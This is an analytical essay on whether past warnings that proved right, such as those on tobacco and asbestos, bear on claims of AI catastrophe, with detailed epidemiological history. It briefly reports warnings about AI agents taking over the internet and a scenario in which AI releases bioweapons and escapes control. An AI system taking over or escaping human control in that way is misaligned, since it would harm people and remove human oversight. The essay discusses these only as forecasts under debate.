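# Correct warnings of catastrophe and what they imply about AI risk

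## The argument from past warnings that proved right

Some AI researchers and company executives warn that advanced AI may kill a large part of humanity or permanently remove human control (the AI catastrophe claim). People who doubt this often list earlier fears that proved unfounded, from coffee houses to overpopulation, and conclude that the fear of AI is unfounded too. The usual reply is a list of warnings that people dismissed and that proved right, such as those about tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline. It also includes warnings that governments acted on in time, the best known being the one about the ozone layer.

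Both lists contain real cases. What they show about AI depends on how their compilers chose the cases and what evidence supported each warning at the time.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Days earlier, two former safety researchers at his company had complained that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. Veiga (2026) wrote in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that the statements had revived a long-running debate. Replies that appealed to history appeared within the week.

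### Fears that came to nothing

In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, written for an Irish technology site, Niall Kitson (2026) summed up the sceptics' case by saying that any new technology brings some "unnecessary and overblown existential panic". He recalled that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and feared that people would become "degenerate serfs". In November, Rikki Schlott (2026) made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Schlott called history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented.

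In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) takes his examples of alarm from war. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller says people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and now about AI. He also complains that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can announce that they were 90 percent right if everyone is still alive in ten years. That is a fair complaint about a single forecast, but a large set of such forecasts is easier to score, since about one in ten ought to come true.

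Coffee drew the most ridicule of any item. The writer Daniel Jeffries recounted its history in a thread with more than 800,000 views, partly reprinted in the newsletter *AI #45*. He wrote that kings and queens saw coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, so they shut them, taxed them and arrested people. Some Muslim rulers condemned coffee as an intoxicant. Jeffries expected AI to follow the same course, and children a decade later to use it without a thought and wonder what the fuss had been about.

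Some later retellings credit the coffee comparison to Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. His documented analogies are similar. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he cited Socrates, who thought writing would ruin people's memories, and the old belief that passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. In a speech at the United Nations, *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he likened limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. There he was responding to the fear that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or bioweapons, which is narrower than the fear of losing control of AI.

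### The reply in steps

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the coffee thread in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He pointed out that people have also worried too little. Tobacco, lead in gasoline, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin all did great harm before enough people took them seriously, and he asked why AI should resemble coffee rather than these. Others had made the point more briefly when the thread appeared, in responses collected in *AI #45*. The journalist Matthew Yglesias remarked that the same thread would have refuted anyone who worried about crack in the 1980s, and Johnathan Mannhart gave the example of Radithor, a drink that contained radium.

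Set out in full, the counter-argument runs like this:

1. Sceptics reason that because earlier fears failed, the fear of AI will probably fail too.
2. Their inference works only if failed fears are typical of warnings in general, or of warnings like those about AI.
3. Some warnings were right, and people dismissed them at the time.
4. A list of failed fears therefore leaves open which group the AI catastrophe claim belongs to.
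5. The right warnings differed from the failed ones in ways that people could have noticed beforehand, for instance in the evidence behind them.
6. The AI catastrophe claim resembles the right warnings in those ways.
7. The AI catastrophe claim therefore deserves more belief than an average warning.

The weak form of the argument stops at the fourth step, while the strong form continues to the seventh. People slide from one to the other in conversation, usually by mentioning tobacco and leaving the listener to draw the conclusion.

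Alexander's list has a gap that matters for both forms: people can worry too little about a danger without anyone having correctly warned of it. A disaster that nobody foresaw is a reason for vigilance, but it is no evidence of how far to trust people who give warnings. Only cases with an identifiable warning, made before the matter was settled, belong in the reply.

### What a single example can show

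Alexander looked for a charitable reading of the coffee argument and could not find one. The sceptics may mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite global cooling and overpopulation, which are not technologies. They may mean that the world has never ended, but the people who feared overpopulation did not predict the end of the world, and predictions of mass death have sometimes come true. Or they may use one case to remind listeners of many others. They would then have to show that groundless panics outnumber neglected dangers, which Alexander thinks nobody has done and perhaps nobody could.

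His more general point is that the weight of an example depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose someone says that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. A war has perhaps a hundred aspects as important as tanks, and each side is bound to be ahead on some of them. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, the tanks are hardly evidence at all, because the search would have found something whichever side was stronger. If the speaker came across the tanks by chance, they are slight evidence, since they are one aspect picked at random from the hundred.

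The coffee example doesn't show how often warnings are wrong, because anyone who searches history for a groundless fear will find one, whether such fears make up nine-tenths of all warnings or one-tenth. Tobacco has the same weakness as an example of a warning that proved right. Alexander admits that his own side argues this way too, citing Ernest Rutherford and the nuclear chain reaction. Only a fair sample of cases would show the proportions, and even then he thinks one more case would mean little compared with the direct evidence on whether AI is dangerous.

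Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in a reply in *AI #45* that a builder who is asked whether a bridge is safe should produce the design and the calculations. He called "Being scared that my bridge will fail is like being scared of coffee!" a very bad answer. But nobody has calculations of that quality showing that AI will cause a catastrophe either, which is a large part of why both sides argue from history instead.

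The sceptics have a better argument than the one in the coffee thread. LeCun complained in Toronto that people have said this kind of thing at every technological change. If people raise the alarm about every technology, safe or dangerous, then alarm alone is not evidence of danger, and we would expect the present warnings even if AI were harmless. This seems right, but it applies only to the fact that people are frightened. It doesn't address their reasons or anything they have measured.

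Lists of groundless fears also omit technologies that people abandoned out of fear. LeCun gave an example to Rudyard Griffiths before the debate. In the 1950s, he said, people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, but the projects ended because having nuclear energy everywhere was too dangerous. He meant this as reassurance that people will not build AI they cannot make safe. But because nobody drives a nuclear car today, nobody ridicules the people who objected to the idea, and it never appears alongside coffee in lists of groundless fears. This is selection bias, because whether people include a case depends on how it turned out.

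### Terms for sorting the cases

Much of the quarrel comes from loose use of a few ideas.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | A set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to say how likely its outcome is | Past warnings about food additives, as a guide to a warning about a new sweetener |
| Counter-reference class | A set of past cases that someone offers in reply to another set | Tobacco and leaded gasoline, in reply to coffee and trains |
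| Base rate | The share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way | If 20 of 100 warnings proved right, the base rate of true warnings is 20 percent |
| Likelihood ratio | How much more often a feature appears among true warnings than among false ones | A feature of 75 percent of true warnings and 25 percent of false ones has a ratio of 3 |
| Vindicated warning | A warning whose predicted harm occurred or later proved real | Smoking causes lung cancer |
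| Warning vindicated by action | A warning that led to measures which prevented the harm, where there is good evidence that the harm would otherwise have come | CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would go on destroying the ozone layer; governments phased them out |
| False alarm | A warning of a harm that later evidence showed to be absent or far smaller than claimed | Train passengers will be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour |

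The probability that a warning is true depends on both the base rate and the likelihood ratio. Suppose that in an invented set of 100 warnings, 20 are true and 80 are false. If nothing else is known about a warning, the odds that it is true are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 15 of the true warnings and 20 of the false ones came from people who had already measured some damage. This feature appears in 75 percent of the true warnings and 25 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. Counting directly gives the same result, since 15 of the 35 warnings with the feature are true. A warning can therefore resemble the true ones in an important respect and still be more likely false than true. When the harm is large enough, a probability well below one half may be reason to act.

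It can be hard to decide which row a real case belongs in. Mueller counts the prime minister's prediction about the next war as a failure, because European civilisation survived and armies hardly used chemical weapons. Alexander lists the same war among the prophecies of mass death that came true. Both judgments are defensible, because Mueller is scoring the exact words and Alexander the general fear. Nuclear war is hard to place for a different reason. Mueller treats it as a failed prediction, yet he also approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If warnings helped produce that restraint, some of them were correct and helped prevent the war they predicted. To establish this, a historian would have to show that the war was otherwise likely.

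### What the weak and strong forms need

The weak form of the argument needs only a handful of undisputed correct warnings to rebut anyone who treats a list of failed ones as proof. This leaves the AI catastrophe claim exactly as probable as it was before the sceptic cited those failures. The weak form does not answer a sceptic who has measured how often warnings fail. If a fair sample of 100 past warnings contained 95 false alarms, the warning about tobacco might well be among the other five, but citing it would not change the false alarm rate.

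The strong form of the argument requires features that are more common in correct warnings than in false ones, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. People must be able to recognise these features before the outcome is known; otherwise the argument relies on hindsight. The disputed part of the AI catastrophe claim must also have them.

Recent versions of the argument tend to miss this last requirement. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies, like tobacco companies, mislead the public to sell a product. She draws on *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of European Environment Agency case studies on hazards that authorities neglected. Her comparison is about how companies behave, and it could be accurate in every detail even if AI posed no threat to human survival. She does not argue that AI poses such a threat, and she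 quotes a passage on the public myths that lead people to see computers as minds.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues from forecasters' track records. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a small research nonprofit, predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. By contrast, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. A good track record is the right sort of evidence to look for, and it counts against sceptics who expected AI to stall. But Bregman grants that the alarmed group's correct predictions were about AI's capabilities. Nobody yet has a track record on whether very capable systems will escape control and kill people.

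### Mocked fears that came true

A reply published in October 2025 argues that many of the mocked doomsayers in the sceptics' examples were right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce the memorising of long poems. The reply also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but it gives no figures. Coffee houses are another example. Charles II of England tried to ban them in 1675, and the researcher known as Davidad, in another of the responses in *AI #45*, thought the king had reason to, because they were spreading information that his enemies could exploit. In 1688 a group of lords invited the Dutch invasion that ended the reign of Charles's brother.

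So the sceptics are often careless when they call a past warning a false alarm. The October reply also concedes that people who feared books, looms and coffee shops overlooked the benefits, and that these things did more good than harm.

Because of that concession, these cases do little to support the strong form. A society that stops reciting epics can gain libraries. People can weigh such losses against the gains, and those who grow up afterwards usually prefer the world they know, even if it would have appalled their ancestors. Mass death can't be reassessed in that way, and extinction would leave nobody to benefit from any gains. Permanent loss of control would also take away the chance to correct the mistake, which people always kept with the loom and the television. A sceptic can accept every case on this list and still expect AI to bring lost jobs, changed habits and a better life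 on the whole.

### Observed and extrapolated harm

Warnings also differ in the evidence available when they were made. Observed-harm evidence comes from damage that has already happened to people or the environment. The doctors who linked smoking with lung cancer had this kind of evidence because they were already treating patients with the disease. Extrapolated-harm evidence comes from theory, experiments, models or smaller precedents that suggest a future harm. The chemists who first warned about CFCs had not observed damage to the ozone layer and reasoned from chemical reactions. Many warnings had some of each kind. Leaded gasoline, for example, poisoned factory workers before researchers could establish what small doses did to everyone else. The historical cases are ordered roughly from observed to extrapolated harm, starting with counts of disease and ending with a weapon that existed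 only in theory.

A warning of AI catastrophe has to be a prediction. Smaller incidents can serve as precedents, but nobody can wait to observe the catastrophe itself before issuing the warning. Amodei's swarm of agents is a projection from present systems. So is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI releases biological weapons in 2030. Tobacco is the most famous example of a warning that proved right, but it is one of the weaker ones for comparison with AI, because a warning based on thousands of patients is much easier to get right. The most relevant cases are those in which experts predicted a harm before anyone had seen it, including the predictions that failed.

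## Counting cases of disease: tobacco and lung cancer

The warning about smoking began with death certificates. Doctors in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947, a fifteenfold rise that far exceeded population growth. Some researchers thought that doctors had merely become better at recognising the disease. Others blamed car exhaust, tarred roads, coal smoke or cigarettes.

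As early as 1898, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, a medical student named Herman Rothmann argued that tobacco dust was behind the growing number of lung cancer cases. In Germany in 1939, F. H. Müller compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of the same ages. Three of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. English-speaking researchers rarely cited the German work until much later, which *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* attributes partly to the war.

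In February 1947 the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, held an informal conference on lung cancer. The conference led Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, to begin their study. *Medicine and the Public* covers the background to the conference.

### Patients and controls

In a case-control study, researchers compare people who already have a disease (the cases) with similar people who do not (the controls) by asking both groups about their past. They can finish within a year or two because they don't have to wait for anyone to fall ill.

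The controls matter a great deal when a habit is common. About 80 percent of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, 2005), so a doctor whose lung cancer patients nearly all smoked learned very little from that about the cause of the disease.

For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of cancer patients. Between April 1948 and October 1949 four almoners, the hospital social workers of the time, interviewed the patients with a fixed list of questions. For each person with lung cancer they also interviewed a patient without cancer, of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. A smoker was anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The results for men were:

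| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Control patients | 622 | 27 | 649 |

The researchers chose equal numbers of men with and without lung cancer, so this table can't be used to calculate a smoker's chance of getting the disease, but it can be used to calculate an odds ratio. Among the men with cancer, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or 323.5. Among the controls, they were 622 to 27, or about 23. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 14. When a disease is rare and the controls are typical of the population the patients came from, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so smokers appeared to be roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer.

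The figure is imprecise because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers. If there had been two more, the odds ratio would have been 7.

The amounts people smoked were firmer evidence. Among male smokers, 26 percent of those with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the controls. Doll and Hill also estimated how many Londoners smoked each amount, and used this to calculate how the risk rose with the amount smoked. They estimated that people who smoked about 10 cigarettes a day had 19 times the risk of non-smokers, and people who smoked about 35 a day had 49 times the risk. They called the assumptions behind these estimates "admittedly speculative".

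They then checked whether biased interviewing could explain their result. The interviewers had nearly always known which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 of the people interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have it. If bias had produced the result, these people would have looked like heavy smokers too. Their smoking habits instead matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

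Doll and Hill reported one finding they could not explain. In their study, 61.6 percent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 percent of the controls, even though smoke ought to do more harm to people who inhale it.

Ernst Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar American study four months earlier. According to Doll and Hill's summary of it, 1.3 percent of the 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, against 14.6 percent of comparable hospital patients, which gives an odds ratio of about 13. Slightly over half of the cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19 percent of the other patients.

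### Following the doctors

Both studies relied on what sick people remembered. A cohort study avoids this by recording people's habits first, then waiting to see who falls ill. In October 1951 Doll and Hill began sending a questionnaire about smoking to Britain's doctors. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that they enrolled 40,701 doctors. Researchers followed the group for fifty years.

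In a lecture published as *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) gave yearly death rates from lung cancer among doctors. The rate was 0.07 per thousand for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked more. The smokers' rates were about 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers' rate. A cause can multiply a small risk by 32 and still leave it small in any one year, so smoking could cause lung cancer even though, as some people pointed out, most smokers never get it.

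### Fisher's hidden cause

R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated but denied that anyone had shown why. In a 1957 letter to the British Medical Journal, he proposed that both were "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype" (quoted in Ding and VanderWeele, 2014, *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*).

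This objection was serious because a gene that made people both crave tobacco and develop lung cancer more easily would make smokers more common among the patients, even if smoking did not cause the disease. If the gene also governed how much people smoked, heavy smokers would have more cancer than light smokers. A cohort study would find the same pattern as a case-control study. An experiment could have settled the question, but nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke for decades.

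Jerome Cornfield, an American government statistician with no degree in statistics, answered by asking how strong the hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some inborn trait causes the cancers. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the trait, and *q* the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. People with the trait get lung cancer at a rate *a*, and people without it at a lower rate *b*, whether or not they smoke. Then:

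- smokers' rate = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)
- non-smokers' rate = *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*)

The risk ratio that researchers observe, *R*, is the first rate divided by the second. It can never be larger than *p*/*q*. To see this, write out *R* ≤ *p*/*q* and multiply both sides by the two denominators:

*q*[*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)] ≤ *p*[*b* + *q*(*a* − *b*)]

The term *pq*(*a* − *b*) appears on both sides and cancels. That leaves *qb* ≤ *pb*, which is true because *q* is smaller than *p*.

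So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker has it, at most one non-smoker in nine can. A ninefold difference in the trait explains a ninefold difference in risk only if nobody without the trait gets lung cancer. If 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have the trait, and it multiplies the risk of cancer by ten, the risk ratio is 9.1 divided by 1.9, or only about 4.8.

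Cornfield thought the inequality "rather obvious" (Leppälä 2023, *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*). In 1978 James Schlesselman proved a second one, that the trait must itself multiply the risk of cancer by at least *R*. Ding and VanderWeele applied later, stricter versions to a gene with three forms, using an American study in which smokers had 10.7 times the risk of nonsmokers. To explain all of the extra risk, the gene's links with smoking and with cancer would each have to be at least that strong, and one would have to reach about 41.

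In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or suggested any such factor. They also answered the statistician Joseph Berkson, who suspected that cohort studies had recruited unusually healthy non-smokers. The effect of such a bias should fade over time, narrowing the gap between the groups, but the gap widened. Zwahlen's 2009 commentary, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes this reasoning as an informal use of likelihood ratios. For each piece of evidence, Cornfield's group asked how much more probable it was if smoking caused cancer than if something else did. When the pieces of evidence are independent, these ratios can be multiplied. Someone who began with odds of 20 to 1 against smoking as the cause, and then met three independent findings that were each five times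 as probable if it was, would end with odds of about 6 to 1 in favour.

Fisher was partly right. In 2012 researchers reported that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, separately, the risk of lung cancer. But Zhang and Small (2026) point out in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that two copies of the variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7 at a given level of smoking. The rise in deaths is also evidence against his explanation, as *Causation, mediation and explanation* argues, because a population's genes do not change enough in 25 years to multiply its lung cancer deaths by fifteen.

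A large ratio is not proof by itself. Zhang and Small give the example of Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, who reported in 1976 that dying cancer patients on high doses of vitamin C lived about 210 days, while similar patients without it lived about 50. The doctors had not matched the patients by stage of disease, and randomised trials later found no benefit. Researchers can use Cornfield's method to work out how strong a hidden cause must be to explain the ratio, but they still need to know enough about the disease to judge whether such a cause exists.

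A warning about coffee rested on weaker evidence than the warning about tobacco. In 1987 researchers reported that pregnant women with a moderate caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of a baby with low birth weight, but the margin of error extended down to 1.1. A small unmeasured difference between the women could explain an increase that small, and a later trial that switched pregnant coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight.

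### Hill's nine viewpoints

By 1965 Hill had spent fifteen years thinking about how to infer a cause from an association. In his lecture that year he listed nine things to consider, and he drew on tobacco for most of them.

1. Strength. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. They died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate, and there Hill found it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise was the real cause.
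2. Consistency. Researchers had found the link with lung cancer in 29 studies that looked back and 7 that followed people forward. Hill gave most weight to agreement between different designs, since repeating one design also repeats its mistakes.
3. Specificity. Critics complained that smokers died more often from many causes. Hill replied that an increase of 10 to 50 percent in other causes of death was quite unlike an increase of 900 to 1,000 percent in lung cancer.
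4. Temporality. The cause has to come first. Hill gave no tobacco evidence here, but the patients of 1950 had all taken up smoking before their symptoms began, and the doctors had described their habits years before they died.
5. Biological gradient. The death rate rose in a straight line with the number of cigarettes smoked each day.
6. Plausibility. Hill said that nobody could demand this, because it depends on the biology of the day. In 1950 the only known carcinogen in tobacco smoke was arsenic.
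7. Coherence. Lung cancer had increased along with smoking, and it killed more men than women. Pathologists had also seen changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and substances from cigarette smoke caused skin cancer in laboratory animals.
8. Experiment. Hill asked whether disease falls when people remove the suspected cause. Doctors who gave up smoking did have less lung cancer, especially if they had stopped at least ten years before.
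9. Analogy. After thalidomide and rubella, Hill thought, doctors would accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. He offered no analogy for tobacco.

Hill refused to turn the list into rules. He said that no item was conclusive and none was indispensable. They were meant to help answer one question: "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". People still turned them into the "Bradford Hill criteria". Even *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026), which warns against this, says he made an exception for temporality, but his text contains no such exception.

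In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain that readers adopted Hill's list of considerations for judging causation but overlooked his advice about decisions. Hill thought the evidence people need depends on what they plan to do. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that seemed to cause cancer. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people stop smoking cigarettes they enjoyed. He added that science is always incomplete and that this is no excuse for delaying action. On this view, a warning can justify a precaution that would do little harm if the warning was wrong, long before the evidence is strong enough for a ban.

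Epidemiologists now trust some of Hill's nine viewpoints less than he did. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared them with three newer ways of judging causes and found little use for coherence or analogy. The paper also argues that people overrate gradients. If crowded housing spreads tuberculosis and heavy drinkers live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis will increase with drinking even if alcohol plays no part. Studies that agree may share a bias. Instead of specificity, the paper suggests looking at an outcome that the suspected cause could not produce, since a link there would expose a hidden cause. Doll and Hill's check on the 209 misdiagnosed patients followed much the same logic. The paper keeps temporality unchanged, and it still counts strength as evidence if researchers weigh it against possible hidden causes, as Cornfield did.

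### From 1950 to the Surgeon General's report

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1950 | Wynder and Graham publish their study |
| September 1950 | Doll and Hill publish theirs |
| October 1951 | The study of British doctors begins |
| 1957 | Fisher proposes a common genetic cause |
| 1958 | E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn report on 187,783 American men |
| 1959 | Cornfield's group replies to the critics, and the US Public Health Service publishes its own assessment |
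| 1962 | The Royal College of Physicians in London reports on smoking |
| January 1964 | The US Surgeon General's committee publishes its report |

The Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. Across seven cohort studies, smokers died of the disease at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. *Smoking and Health* rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no excess deaths. The company had compared its own workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

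Much of the evidence against smoking was available in 1950. That year, two teams in different countries found a large association between smoking and lung cancer, the risk rose with the amount smoked, and the London team had tested for the obvious sources of bias. Cornfield's algebra required only a risk ratio, so someone could have used it then. These features of the evidence also distinguish the tobacco warning from the caffeine warning.

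In 1950 nobody had yet recorded people's smoking and then waited to see who died, or compared large numbers of people who had given up with people who had not. Most of the laboratory work on smoke also came later. A reader could reasonably have waited for the doctors' results before being sure. By 1959 those results were available, and Cornfield and colleagues judged the evidence sufficient for public health measures. They thought people would already have accepted the evidence if the product had been new and had not supported a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion".

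## Worker illness and low-dose studies: asbestos and leaded gasoline

Doll and Hill's results applied directly to the public because the patients in the London hospitals had smoked much as millions of other people did. The first people to fall ill from asbestos and leaded gasoline, however, were factory workers, who took in far more of these substances than anyone outside. Few people disputed for long that the exposure had harmed the workers, but they disagreed about what the workers' illness meant for everyone else.

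### Scarred lungs in the asbestos mills

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, fireproof fibres, which manufacturers began to spin and weave on a large scale in the late nineteenth century. In 1898 Britain's women factory inspectors named asbestos work among four dusty trades that endangered workers' health. Lucy Deane, one of the inspectors, reported that the particles looked "sharp, glass-like, jagged" under a microscope and that breathing them had proved harmful, as might have been expected.

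Britain did not regulate asbestos dust until 1931, and historians have generally blamed officials for the delay. In *Too little, too late*, Bartrip (1998) argues that these historians rely on hindsight. Asbestos took up less than six lines of the factory inspectors' 536-page report for 1899, the main textbooks on occupational disease did not cover it, and an official inquiry in 1917 found no new evidence against it. Yet Thomas Legge, the medical inspector who had examined Deane's dust, later wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention were badly missed". Both views are defensible. Deane was right, but she had not counted the sick, and an official had little reason to pick out her remark from dozens about other dusts. Better ventilation would still have been a sensible precaution, and some manufacturers were already installing it.

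In 1924 William Cooke described the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of an asbestos factory in Rochdale. She had tuberculosis, so it was uncertain whether asbestos had killed her. Four years later a Glasgow hospital treated an asbestos worker who had badly scarred lungs but no sign of tuberculosis, and the government ordered a survey.

In their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, Merewether and Price (1930) estimated that about 2,200 workers in Britain were exposed to almost pure asbestos dust. Merewether, a doctor, examined 363 of them, leaving out people whose earlier jobs in mines or quarries might have scarred their lungs.

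| Years employed | Workers examined | Workers with definite scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 363 | 95 | 26% |

The overall figure of 26 percent overstates how common the disease was among people then in the trade, because Merewether had chosen workers with long service. Of the 775 people employed at several factories, 62 percent had been there for less than five years. Applying the rates in the table to those 775 gives about 94 cases, or just under one in eight. However, all but one of the people Merewether examined were at work that day, so he missed nearly everyone who had become too ill to continue, and this made the danger look smaller.

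He also found that after 10 to 14 years, 7 percent of the workers in spinning and similar processes had scarred lungs, against 49 percent of those in dustier jobs such as carding and weaving. Merewether and Price concluded that general scarring required a certain minimum of dust, so the disease should almost disappear if manufacturers reduced the dust enough.

The 1931 regulations followed this reasoning and applied to listed processes in asbestos factories. This was a sensible way to prevent scarring, but nobody had yet shown that asbestos caused cancer, which might develop after much smaller doses.

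### Cancer in the factory and outside it

The first evidence on cancer came from Germany, where three papers in 1938 linked lung cancer with asbestosis, as doctors now called the scarring. According to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, two of the researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, also produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer in people with asbestosis eligible for compensation, but British researchers had to rediscover the link.

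In 1955, Richard Doll published a study of asbestos factory workers against the wishes of their company. He followed 113 men who had worked in dusty parts of the factory for at least 20 years, and calculated how many would have died at the same rates as other men. He expected 15.4 deaths and found 39. For lung cancer he expected 0.8 deaths and found 11, about 14 times as many.

Smoking could not easily account for this. Most British men smoked, so even if all 113 workers had done so, the expected number of lung cancer deaths would have risen only from 0.8 to about 1. For smoking to explain all 11 deaths, the workers would have had to smoke far more heavily than other smokers. But all 11 men had asbestosis, so it still seemed possible that factories could prevent the cancers by preventing asbestosis.

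The American doctor Irving Selikoff studied workers who used asbestos products rather than made them. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), he and his colleagues traced 632 insulation workers from the New York area who had joined their union before 1943. Their exposure was lighter and less regular than that of mill workers. By the end of 1962, 42 of them had died of lung cancer, compared with about six expected from national death rates. Another four had died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen so rare that some pathologists had doubted it was a separate disease.

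Mesothelioma also connected asbestos with illness in people who had never worked with it. In the mid-1950s a doctor in South Africa's Northern Cape noticed several of these tumours among his patients. He and two colleagues suspected the local asbestos mines, but none of the patients worked at a mine at the time. They included housewives, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant. The doctors then asked where each patient had lived since childhood.

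Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand described 33 cases in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (1960). They found probable asbestos exposure in all but one, and 28 patients had some connection with the Cape asbestos field. One patient, an accountant, had spent his early childhood in a mining town and left at the age of seven. His only later contact with the industry was auditing a mine's books.

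Wagner and colleagues had no control patients, and in a mining district many healthy people would also have had some contact with asbestos. Their best evidence for a real connection was that the tumour was rare elsewhere in South Africa. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 lungs over five years without diagnosing another case.

*Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, a London study by Newhouse and Thompson (1965), added a control group, comparing the histories of 76 patients with mesothelioma with those of 76 patients who had other diseases. Forty of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the controls, an odds ratio of about 8. Several of the forty were women who had washed their husbands' work clothes. One man's only known exposure was the dust his sister brought home from an asbestos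 factory when he was a boy.

That left 36 mesothelioma patients and 67 controls who had no contact with asbestos through work or family. Eleven of the 36 had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, compared with five of the 67. The numbers are small, and the researchers may have questioned the families of mesothelioma patients more thoroughly than they questioned the controls. Like Doll and Hill, they could partly check for this by looking at misdiagnosed patients. Pathologists had at first diagnosed mesothelioma in another 17 patients and later revised the diagnosis. The researchers traced 16 of them and found that none had been exposed to asbestos.

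Of the 31 mesothelioma patients who had worked with asbestos, only 10 had done jobs covered by the 1931 regulations. The rules applied to the dustiest workplaces, but unprotected people elsewhere also developed the cancer.

### Latency

Latency is the delay between first exposure to a hazard and the disease it causes. The London patients died 16 to 55 years after their first exposure.

| Exposure | Patients | Average age at first exposure | Average years from first exposure to death |
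|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | 23 | 22.5 | 29.4 |
| Living with an asbestos worker | 9 | 17.9 | 37.9 |
| Insulation work | 8 | 15.6 | 38.4 |
| Living near a factory | 11 | 8.5 | 48.6 |

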